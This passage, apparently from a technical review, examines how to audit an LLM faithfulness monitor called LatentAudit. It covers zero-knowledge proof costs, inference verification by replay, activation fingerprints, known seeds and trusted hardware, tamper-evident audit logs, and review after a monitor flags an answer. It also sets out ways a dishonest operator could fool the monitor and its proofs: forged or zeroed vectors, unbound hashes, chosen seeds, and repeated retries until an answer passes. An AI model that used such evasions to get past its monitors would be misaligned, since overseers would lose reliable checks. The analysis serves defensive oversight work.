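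A range check solves this by proving that the threshold minus the distance is a small number. The prover supplies the binary digits of the difference. One constraint per digit, b(1 − b) = 0, forces each digit to be 0 or 1, and another checks that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the difference. If the scaled threshold is 8 and the distance is 5, the difference is 3, or 00011 in five binary digits. If the threshold is 5 and the distance is 8, the difference is −3, which is 94 modulo 97. That doesn't fit in five digits, so no valid proof exists.

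Zakharov and colleagues use about 254 such constraints to find the sign of a number. LatentAudit's comparison could use around 64, since a squared distance in the thousands with 48 fractional bits fits in 64 bits.

The inputs need limits too. With p = 97, a gap of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps around to 3, so a large gap looks small. Unless something else guarantees the size of the activations, a sound circuit must also range-check the coordinates of the gap. At 32 digits each, 4,096 coordinates need about 131,000 constraints, though lookup tables can greatly reduce this number. Yu and colleagues write their inequality modulo p and don't describe any range checks. EZKL, the software they name for building the circuit, may add them automatically.

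### Counting the multiplications

Because LatentAudit's 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is part of the witness, the circuit must multiply each private entry by a private coordinate of the gap, which takes about 16.8 million constraints. Combining the results with the gap takes another 4,096.

The way LatentAudit estimates its covariance offers a large saving that Yu and colleagues don't mention. Because of shrinkage, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a part of rank 199 at most. Its inverse has the same form, so the squared distance equals

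(‖x‖² − Σⱼ cⱼ(uⱼ · x)²) / λμ

where x is the gap, the uⱼ are at most 199 directions with known weights cⱼ, and λμ is the constant from the shrinkage formula. Computing this takes about 820,000 multiplications, one-twentieth of the original number.

Publishing the matrix and writing it into the circuit saves even more in Groth16. Each row of M then becomes a weighted sum with known constants, and one constraint per coordinate is enough:

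xᵢ · (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ) = tᵢ

Adding up the 4,096 values tᵢ gives the squared distance and needs no further multiplication. For a linear probe with public weights, the score is a weighted sum, so computing it requires no multiplication of unknowns. The circuit doesn't need the logistic function either, because it can compare the weighted sum directly with a converted threshold.

| Monitor | Constraints for multiplication |
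|---|---|
| Distance with a private matrix | 16.8 million |
| Distance with a private matrix of rank 199 plus the identity | 0.82 million |
| Distance with a public matrix fixed in the circuit | 4,096 |
| Linear probe with private weights | 4,096 |
| Linear probe with public weights fixed in the circuit | 0 |

All five designs also need range checks, and the numbers assume that the circuit performs each multiplication directly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that checks a whole matrix product with one equation at a random value. This can reduce the number of constraints in Groth16 to the order of n for matrices with n rows. The prover must commit to the matrix before learning the random value, since it could otherwise choose a wrong product that passes the check. Standard Groth16 cannot do this efficiently, so the method needs an extension.

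Even with the matrix fixed in the circuit, the prover still has to multiply its 16.8 million entries to find the values that satisfy the constraints. Verma and colleagues measured 402 processor cycles for one multiplication of the large numbers that proof systems use. At that rate, the multiplications would take about two seconds on one 3 GHz core. A specially written prover could be much faster, because LatentAudit's rounded values are small enough for ordinary integer arithmetic.

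A fixed matrix also makes recalibration harder. Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* that Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit, while PlonK, another proof system, can reuse one setup. A hospital that re-estimated its matrix every month would need 12 Groth16 setups a year. It could change the threshold without a new setup, because the threshold is a public input.

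### Could a proof take 12 milliseconds?

Yu and colleagues give the proving time as 11.2 ms in one place and 11.9 ms in another, and don't name the hardware. Measured times for other Groth16 circuits provide a rough comparison:

| Source | Constraints | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking ZK-Friendly Hash Functions and SNARK Proving Systems for EVM-compatible Blockchains* (2024) | 14,295 | 1.6 s |
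| The same benchmark | 40,920 | 4.1 s |
| Zakharov and colleagues | 1.57 million | 8.3 s |
| Zakharov and colleagues | 12.0 million | 87.5 s |
| Zakharov and colleagues | 31.8 million | 230 s |

The benchmark's provers took around 100 microseconds per constraint, and those of Zakharov and colleagues took 5 to 7. Differences in software can explain a gap this large. *Hermes Seal* (2026), which proves statements about data from autonomous vehicles, reports proving times for one circuit of 300 ms with the program SnarkJS, 11 ms with the faster rapidsnark, and 5 ms with rapidsnark on a graphics card.

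The reported proving time is very unlikely for a circuit with 16.8 million constraints. At the speed that Zakharov and colleagues measured on a 16-thread processor, a proof for LatentAudit's private matrix would take about two minutes, roughly 10,000 times as long as reported. Verma and colleagues found that graphics cards were up to about 200 times faster than their own processor baseline. Even that full speed-up would only reduce the two-minute estimate to 0.6 seconds, which is still about 50 times the reported time.

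*Sisu* (2024) gives a more direct estimate for an older graphics card. Most of the proving time in Groth16 goes to multi-scalar multiplication, which adds up millions of multiples of points on an elliptic curve. One such sum with 2²⁴ terms took 3.6 seconds. LatentAudit's matrix has 2²⁴ entries, and a Groth16 proof needs the equivalent of five or six of these sums, so these sums alone would take about 20 seconds.

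If the matrix is public, the estimate is much closer to the claim. At 5 to 7 microseconds each, 4,096 constraints take 20 to 30 ms. Checking the size of every coordinate digit by digit would raise this to between 0.7 and 1 second, though lookup tables would reduce that. A fast machine with a specially written prover might reach 12 ms in this design. But a public matrix contradicts Yu and colleagues' description of it as part of the witness.

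The abstract and the final equation refer to Groth16, but the method section describes a circuit for Halo2, a different proof system related to PlonK. The difference matters because a fixed matrix adds work in Halo2. *TeleSparse* (2025) reduces this work by skipping entries that are zero, but an inverse covariance matrix usually has few of them.

EZKL, which uses Halo2, has been slow in independent tests. Zakharov and colleagues needed 1,310 seconds to prove one run of a small network with two million parameters, about an eighth as many as the entries in LatentAudit's matrix. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports that EZKL took 19.3 seconds for a network block with vectors of only 64 numbers and ran out of memory on larger ones. Developers can wrap a Halo2 proof inside a Groth16 proof to reduce the computation needed for the final check, but this adds proving time, and Yu and colleagues don't describe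 such a step.

The reported 12 ms may come from a smaller test circuit or cover only part of the process. Readers can't check this without the code, the hardware details or the number of constraints.

### The price of a public check

Yu and colleagues propose that a program on the Ethereum blockchain check the proof, so that anyone can see the result. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Yu and colleagues report that each check uses 420,000 gas with 8-bit rounding, 580,000 with 16-bit and 1.2 million with 32-bit.

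This increase is odd for Groth16. Finer rounding may enlarge the circuit, but the gas used by the check depends only on the number of public inputs, which is three at every precision. The 16-bit figure is also high compared with the roughly 217,000 gas used by the Groth16 check in *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026). That paper built proofs for reward models, which score the answers of other language models.

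The dollar figures are more seriously inconsistent. Yu and colleagues put the total cost of LatentAudit at $0.0017 per answer, including an on-chain check on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. In an appendix, they price the same check at $1.09 on Arbitrum and $21.77 on Ethereum. The monitor costs $0.0006 without a proof, so the first figure leaves $0.0011 for the check. This is almost exactly a thousandth of $1.09, so a unit error is likely, although the lower figure might instead assume that 1,000 answers share one check.

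At 1,000 answers a day, the checks would cost either about $1 or more than $1,000 daily. At the higher price of $1.09, each check would cost about seven times as much as the GPT-4o judge, which Yu and colleagues price at $0.15 per answer.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the prover knows some vectors and a matrix that satisfy the inequality. The circuit that Yu and colleagues describe doesn't check that these come from the stated model or answer. A dishonest operator could set a, v and M to zero. The squared distance would then be zero, which is below any positive threshold, so the proof would be valid for every answer. The operator could also submit a copy of the real evidence vector as the answer vector.

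The hash among the public inputs is supposed to tie the proof to a particular generation, but neither of the two constraints uses it. In Groth16, a public input that appears in no constraint contributes nothing to P in the verifier's equation, so the same proof would pass with the hash of a different answer. Software can add a constraint to stop people from changing the hash later, but this wouldn't show that the vectors belong to the hashed text.

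Liao and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem. They took an ordinary proof that a model had produced a score, prepared it for checking on a blockchain, and then changed the accompanying information, such as details of the request and the model. The proof remained valid after all six kinds of change. To prevent this, a circuit must check the activations against a commitment from the model run.

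The operator also computes the answer and evidence vectors before the circuit begins. An error or a deliberate change at this stage gives the circuit the wrong vectors, and the proof then shows only that the score was calculated correctly from them.

The inequality can prove only that an answer passed. If an answer has no proof, the monitor may have flagged it, or the operator may never have submitted it. A regulator who wants to know how often the monitor flags answers would need a circuit that proves either verdict and a complete list of the answers.

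Even a perfect link to the model run wouldn't show that the score measures faithfulness. Yu and colleagues state this limit. If the monitor gives an unsupported answer a low distance, the operator can produce a valid proof that the distance is low.

### When a signed log is enough

More simply, the hospital could record each question, answer, score, passages, vectors and threshold, and sign the entry with a cryptographic key. If it sends every signed entry to the regulator immediately, it can't later change the entry or deny having made it. The two vectors add about 16 KB per answer.

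The signature doesn't prove that the calculation is correct, but a regulator with access to the vectors and the matrix can repeat the calculation in about a millisecond. A signed log is therefore enough for internal audits and for outside inspectors who have agreed to keep the data confidential. Yu and colleagues likewise consider the proof necessary only when the public must be able to verify the calculation.

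A proof is more useful when the people checking the score don't trust the operator and aren't allowed to see its data. Liao and colleagues describe a marketplace where workers submit answers, one company scores the answers and another pays the workers according to the scores. The paying company needs evidence that the scoring company used the agreed model, but the scoring company doesn't want to reveal that model. A proof also helps when a program releases payments automatically, because the program can't inspect confidential records first.

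Even in the marketplace, a signed log would work at least as well as the circuit that Yu and colleagues describe, because both rely on the operator to supply the vectors honestly. An operator who wants a bad answer to pass can choose the input vectors and still compute the score correctly. The log also contains the answer and its passages, so a reader with access to it can check directly whether the passages support the answer.

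## Linking the score to the model run and to an audit record

The circuit for LatentAudit's inequality accepts whatever vectors the operator supplies. An auditor who wants to rely on a score therefore has to trace it back to the model and the documents, and forward to what the system did with the answer. Each link in this chain can fail separately:

| Link | What could be wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
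| Weights | The operator ran a smaller or more heavily quantized model | A hash of the weights, published before the run |
| Prompt and evidence | The log omits a hidden instruction, or lists passages the model never received | A hash of the full token sequence, including the system prompt |
| Model run | A person or another model wrote the answer | A proof, a replay with a known sampling seed, or a statement signed by trusted hardware |
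| Activations | The vectors come from another layer, answer or model | A commitment to that layer's output, or a replay |
| Score | The arithmetic is wrong, or the probe is an old version | A recalculation, or a proof of the calculation |
| Threshold | The operator raised it after seeing the score | A calibration record with an earlier, independently confirmed date |
| Action | The log says "withheld", but the user saw the answer | A signed receipt on the user's device |

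A hash of the weights is useful only if the auditor knows which model it belongs to. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a registry publishes the hash when the developer releases the model. Anyone can recompute the hash for an open model. For a closed model, an evaluator could sign the hash of the version it tested. The auditor also needs the complete token sequence, because if the prompt contained a hidden instruction, a valid proof would apply to a different prompt from the one the auditor sees.

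### Checking the score and checking who wrote the answer

An auditor who has the weights and the text can recompute the score by running the finished answer through the model, regardless of who or what wrote it. If the monitor reads layer 16 of 32, the run can stop at that layer. To show that the model wrote the answer, the auditor needs to run all 32 layers and also needs the random choices made during sampling.

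If the observer is a public model, an auditor can repeat the whole check with only the passages, the question and the answer, and the generator can stay closed. The auditor can't tell from this check which model wrote the answer, but a hospital that wants to know whether its guidelines support an answer doesn't need that information. The more demanding methods below matter mainly when the monitor reads a closed generator's own states, when the auditor isn't allowed to see the text, or when the operator has promised to use a particular model.

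### Proving the whole run

NanoZK, which Wang designed, proves each layer separately and publishes a commitment to the hidden states between layers:

B = h₁G₁ + h₂G₂ + … + rU

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the Gs and U are public points on an elliptic curve, and r is a random number that hides the activations. One proof shows that layer 16's output matches B, and the next shows that layer 17's input matches the same B, so the operator can't swap the vectors between layers. A circuit for the faithfulness score could take B as a public input and prove that the scored vector comes from it. This would close the gap in LatentAudit's proof, but Wang doesn't build such a circuit.

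The obstacle is model size. Llama-3-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the largest complete layer that Wang timed used vectors of 128 and took 94 seconds to prove on a CPU. The figure of about 68 seconds per layer for vectors of 768 numbers, on a graphics card, is a projection.

An auditor can save time by verifying only some of the layers. Checking 8 of 32 layers at random finds a single altered layer 25% of the time. If every run has one altered layer, checking ten runs independently this way finds at least one alteration 94% of the time. The auditor must choose the layers after the operator has published the commitments, or the operator can tamper with the layers that won't be checked.

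*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* targets a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, but reports times only for individual components. One matrix product for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or nearly 57 hours. About 95% of that time went to proofs about the weight matrix, and the paper proposes reusing those proofs for later requests. But they depend on the random value used to check each product, so an operator who reused them would apparently know that value in advance and could cheat.

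Solberg's system, Sable, has produced proofs of complete runs of models with about 32 billion parameters. It replaces the floating-point model with one that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rule for every rounding step. The proof covers all generated tokens, the random choices in sampling, and the rule for when the answer stops, so the operator can't cut an answer short unnoticed. Proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B with a total of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents at rental prices.

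A service with 1,000 such requests a day would need slightly more than one graphics card to produce the proofs, which would take up about 132 GiB a day. Each proof takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs, or 19 days' worth at this rate, would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights of a closed model.

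The whole-number model also behaves differently from the original. On Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. The operator has to serve this version to users because the proof doesn't cover the original. A monitor would need new tests on this version's answers.

Sable's commitments cover the residual stream, so a proof could in principle include a faithfulness score. A linear probe on averaged hidden states fits well, because its score is one weighted sum of committed values, and Sable already proves sums of this kind. Sable rotates the residual stream to spread out very large activations, so the probe's direction would need the same rotation. For example, the hidden state (3, 2) has a score of 3 along the direction (1, 0). A quarter turn changes the state to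 (−2, 3) and the direction to (0, 1), and the score is still 3. Rounding would change real scores slightly, so the threshold would need checking. Solberg doesn't report an experiment with a probe.

Proofs for larger models exist, but they cover less of the answer. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Proving a batch of 24 prompts took 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token text. A looser option checks every token of a stored reply, but FlashProve doesn't verify the random choices in sampling.

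*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate system meant to prove ordinary floating-point runs without changing how the operator serves the model, which would avoid Sable's loss of accuracy. The main reported proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that this version hides all private data is still incomplete.

### Replay with activation fingerprints

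In a replay, an auditor with a copy of the weights runs the recorded text through the model again. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the recorded tokens in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times.

TOPLOC adds a fingerprint of the original run. The provider saves the positions and values of the largest activations in the last hidden layer, encoded compactly as a polynomial. The auditor runs the model on the same text and compares its activations with the saved ones. A mismatch suggests that the provider used different weights or a different number format. A newer method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by random projection instead. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it can detect 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above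 0.999 from as few as two tokens.

A matching fingerprint shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model wrote it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could write any answer, run it through the model afterwards, and save a genuine fingerprint. This is less of a problem for a faithfulness score, which concerns the text regardless of who wrote it. The fingerprint from the last layer also doesn't verify a vector that the operator claims came from layer 16, so the auditor has to read layer 16 during the replay and recompute the score from it.

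### Why replay needs a tolerance

Rounding depends on the order in which a graphics card adds numbers, so even a correct replay rarely reproduces every number exactly. An activation might be 0.3712 in the original run and 0.3713 in the replay. This difference is harmless, but the two values have completely different hashes. Auditors must therefore compare the values and accept small differences, unless the operator uses software with a fixed order of operations or whole-number arithmetic like Sable's.

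Feeding the recorded tokens back to the model, instead of having it generate the answer again, keeps the gaps small because the text can't diverge.

The operator and auditor can set the tolerance by replaying honest runs on the approved hardware. The rule for limiting false alarms applies here too. If the tolerance is the largest gap in 299 independent honest replays, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of honest runs will exceed it. They should also replay runs with a forbidden change, such as heavier quantization, to check that those runs exceed the tolerance.

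Even a small tolerance can affect a verdict. If the threshold is 0.550, the recorded score 0.549 and the replayed score 0.551, the replay changes a pass to a flag even though both runs were done honestly. An auditor should count such a record as undecided, and investigate if an unusual share of records falls just below the threshold.

### Replay with a known sampling seed

To test whether the model wrote the answer, the auditor also needs the sampling seed, the number that determines the random choices. Suppose the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.7 and 1925 a probability of 0.3 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year. The software uses the seed to generate a number between 0 and 1, and writes 1889 if that number is below 0.7. If the number is 0.62, the output must be 1889, so a recorded answer of 1925 is suspect.

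Rounding matters most when the random draw falls near the boundary between two tokens. With a draw of 0.699, a replay that computes a probability of 0.698 for 1889 would choose 1925, even though the original run was carried out as claimed. Token-DiFR therefore estimates how likely each recorded token is, given the known seed and normal numerical noise. It needs no stored activations and can detect 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

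The operator must not choose the seed, because it could then try many seeds and keep an answer it likes. Sable computes the seed from the prompt, the hash of the weights and a random number supplied by the user. The operator could still refuse to answer until the user sends a more convenient number, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

### Trusted hardware and checks by the user

Trusted hardware runs a program in protected memory, computes a hash of the program, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares this hash with that of the approved program. If the approved program loads the weights, checks their hash, runs the model and computes the faithfulness score, one signature can cover all of these steps.

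The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* lists limited memory and side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from signals such as timing) among the weaknesses. The signature identifies only which program ran, so it will be valid even if the program reads the wrong layer.

*Maverick* (2026) describes another option, in which the user's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications during the run. A standard way to check a product y = Wx is to choose a secret random vector r, compute rᵀW once in advance, and test whether (rᵀW)x equals rᵀy. For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x be (1, 1), so the correct y is (3, 7). With r = (2, 1), rᵀW is (5, 8), and (rᵀW)x and rᵀy both equal 13. If the server returns (4, 7) instead, rᵀy is 15, and the mismatch reveals the error.

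With Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the user's computer had to store only 3.3 GB, and the server did no extra work. Since the user's computer sees the inputs and outputs of the matrix multiplications, it could probably compute a probe's score itself. The approach suits open models best, because anyone who collects enough inputs and outputs of a matrix can solve for its entries.

The main methods compare as follows:

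| Method | What the auditor trusts | Measured cost | Largest model tested | Access to the monitored layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | Cryptography and the published hash of the weights | 94 s for one small layer | Complete layers of width 128 | Yes, through a commitment for each layer |
| ZK-DeepSeek | The same | 57 hours for one matrix product | Parts of a 671-billion-parameter model | Only with an added link to the score |
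| Sable | The same | 92.5 s and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 32 billion parameters | Committed, but the proof would need an added score |
| Fingerprint replay (TOPLOC) | The auditor's own computer and copy of the weights | One parallel pass; no time given by Rinberg and colleagues | Not given by Rinberg and colleagues | Yes, during the replay |
| Replay with a known seed | The same, plus a seed the operator can't choose | One parallel pass and no stored activations | 30 billion parameters | Yes, during the replay |
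| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the approved software | No measurement in these papers | No measurement in these papers | Yes, if the approved software contains the monitor |

Replay is the best choice for most audits if the auditor may hold the weights and read the text. It adds little overhead and gives direct access to any layer. Proofs are worth their overhead when the auditor may not have the weights, but Sable, the only system here with a measured proof of a complete answer from a large model, doesn't yet protect the weights.

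### One audit record

An audit record has to contain enough to repeat the check. For a question about a drug dose, the hospital's record could look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time and previous record's hash | 48,213; 14:02 on 5 October 2026; hash | Fixes the record's place in the log |
| Generator | Hash of the weights; software version; bfloat16 | Identifies the model and how it ran |
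| Prompt | Hash of all input tokens, including the system prompt | Reveals hidden or altered instructions |
| Evidence | Hash and document version of each passage, in order | Shows which guidelines the model received |
| Answer | Hash of the output tokens; sampling settings and seed | Identifies the text and allows a replay |
| Monitor | Probe version 7; output of layer 16; average over all answer tokens; 32-bit arithmetic | Specifies the calculation |
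| Calibration | Hash of the labelled set; 1 September 2026; 5% false-alarm budget | Shows where the threshold came from |
| Result | Score 0.62; threshold 0.55; flagged | Records the verdict |
| Action | Withheld; sent to a pharmacist; hash of the text finally shown | Shows what the user received |
| Human verdict | Unsupported; pharmacist; 6 October 2026 | Supplies a label for later calibration |

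The monitor field must record whether "layer 16" means the hidden state before or after that layer, and which tokens the monitor averaged. The LatentAudit paper names two different layers, which shows how easily this detail gets lost.

An auditor can use a hash to confirm a text but not to read it, so the hospital must keep the text in a separate, encrypted store. It should also add a random number to each text before hashing it. Otherwise anyone who sees the log could hash a few likely answers, such as "yes" and "no", and find the one that matches. If the hospital has to delete a patient's data, it can delete the text and the random number but leave the hash in the log.

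The record can omit the hidden states because a replay can reproduce them within the tolerance. Storing the averaged vector would let an auditor check the arithmetic without running the model.

### A log that reveals changes

A signature stops outsiders from altering a record, but the hospital holds the key and could sign a new version. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each record's hash covers the previous hash as well as the record itself:

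Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

As a toy example, suppose each new hash is three times the previous one plus the record, keeping only the remainder after division by 97, and the starting value is 0. The records 10, 20 and 30 give the hashes 10, 50 and 83. If someone changes the second record to 21, the hashes become 10, 51 and 86, so the change is detectable from the last hash. A real hash function also makes it practically impossible to find different records with the same final hash.

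The chain alone isn't enough, because the hospital could change an old record and recompute every later hash. It therefore has to send the latest hash at regular intervals to someone outside its control, such as the regulator. If it does so every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection. The human verdict on an answer usually arrives more than an hour later, so it goes into the log as a new record that refers to the answer's original record.

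A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one remains, which makes single records easier to check. In a log of about a million records, 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to show that a given record belongs to the log.

None of these steps prevents the hospital from logging a false score, which the chain would then preserve. The chain also can't reveal an answer that the hospital never logged. To find missing records, the system can give each user a signed receipt with the record number, and the auditor can ask test questions and look for them in the log.

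### Re-checking a random sample

An auditor can check for false records by replaying a random sample of answers. If 1% of records are false, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this is 4.95%, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs 2,995 records for the same chance.

This assumes that the check recognises every false record. If it recognises only 80% of them, the effective detection rate is 0.8%, and the sample has to grow to 373 records. A replay might miss some false records, such as forgeries that fall within the numerical tolerance.

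The auditor must choose the sample after receiving the hash that fixes the log. Otherwise, the hospital could correct only the chosen records. Sampling also makes slow or expensive methods practical. At Sable's speed, proving 299 requests of 4,096 tokens would take 7.7 hours and cost about $19. Running a 3-billion-parameter observer on 299 answers would take about 18 seconds, at the 60 ms per answer that Rathmayr and colleagues measured.

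If the check finds no false records in the sample, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the log's records are false in a way the check can detect. This result doesn't measure how often the monitor is wrong.

### After a flag

A flag doesn't say what went wrong. The search may have missed the right guideline, or the model may have misread a good one. The hospital can first withhold the answer and show the retrieved passages on their own, so that staff still get something useful. What happens next should depend on the likely cause and the possible harm:

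| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The passages don't address the question | Search again with a reworded query, then write and score a new answer |
| The passages are relevant and the score is close to the threshold | Ask a judge model |
| The answer concerns a dose or another high-risk decision | Send it to a person |
| No reviewer is available in time | Keep the answer back and say that the guidelines gave no confirmed answer |

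Repeated attempts can defeat the monitor. Suppose it catches 80% of unsupported answers and the system keeps generating answers until one passes. If the passages don't contain the answer and every attempt is unsupported, the chance that one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming the monitor's errors are independent. The system should therefore allow only one or two retries, change the evidence between them, and log every attempt.

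A judge reduces the number of answers people have to review but lets some errors through. Suppose the same monitor flags 170 of 1,000 answers, of which 80 are unsupported. A judge then confirms 90% of the unsupported answers and clears 80% of the false alarms. People review 90 answers instead of 170, and 72 of the 90 are real errors. But the judge has released 8 unsupported answers that the monitor had caught, so a hospital may want to skip the judge for questions about doses.

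### Using human verdicts

The hospital can estimate how many errors the monitor catches if reviewers check both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose the monitor flags 1,700 of 10,000 answers in a month. Reviewers label 200 flagged answers and find 94 unsupported, then label 300 unflagged answers and find 7 unsupported.

Scaling each result up to its group gives about 799 unsupported answers among the flagged and 194 among the unflagged. The monitor therefore caught about 80% of the errors, and the base rate is about 10%. Pooling the 500 labels without scaling would overstate these figures as 93% and 20%, because the reviewers checked a much larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones. The 80% estimate is rough because it relies on only 7 errors found among 300 unflagged answers. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

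All 500 labels can help retrain the probe. The rule for setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate needs a separate sample, chosen at random from all answers. Including extra flagged answers would add too many high-scoring faithful answers to the calibration set and push the threshold too high. Reviewers should also judge each answer before they see its score, or the score may influence their verdict.

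### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Whether a hospital's guideline assistant counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. It may if it is sold as medical-device software for treatment decisions, but a tool for finding passages may not.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies the minimum contents of the logs only for remote biometric identification, where they include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as the hospital, and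 requires them to monitor the system and report risks. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change how long providers and deployers may keep the logs.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

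None of the three articles requires operators to store activations, compute a faithfulness score or use a hash chain. But if a hospital relies on a monitor to control risk, a flag is plausibly an event that helps identify risk, so the log should include the score, the threshold and the action taken. Six months of logs are of little use for a replay unless the hospital also keeps the matching model weights, probe and software for that long.
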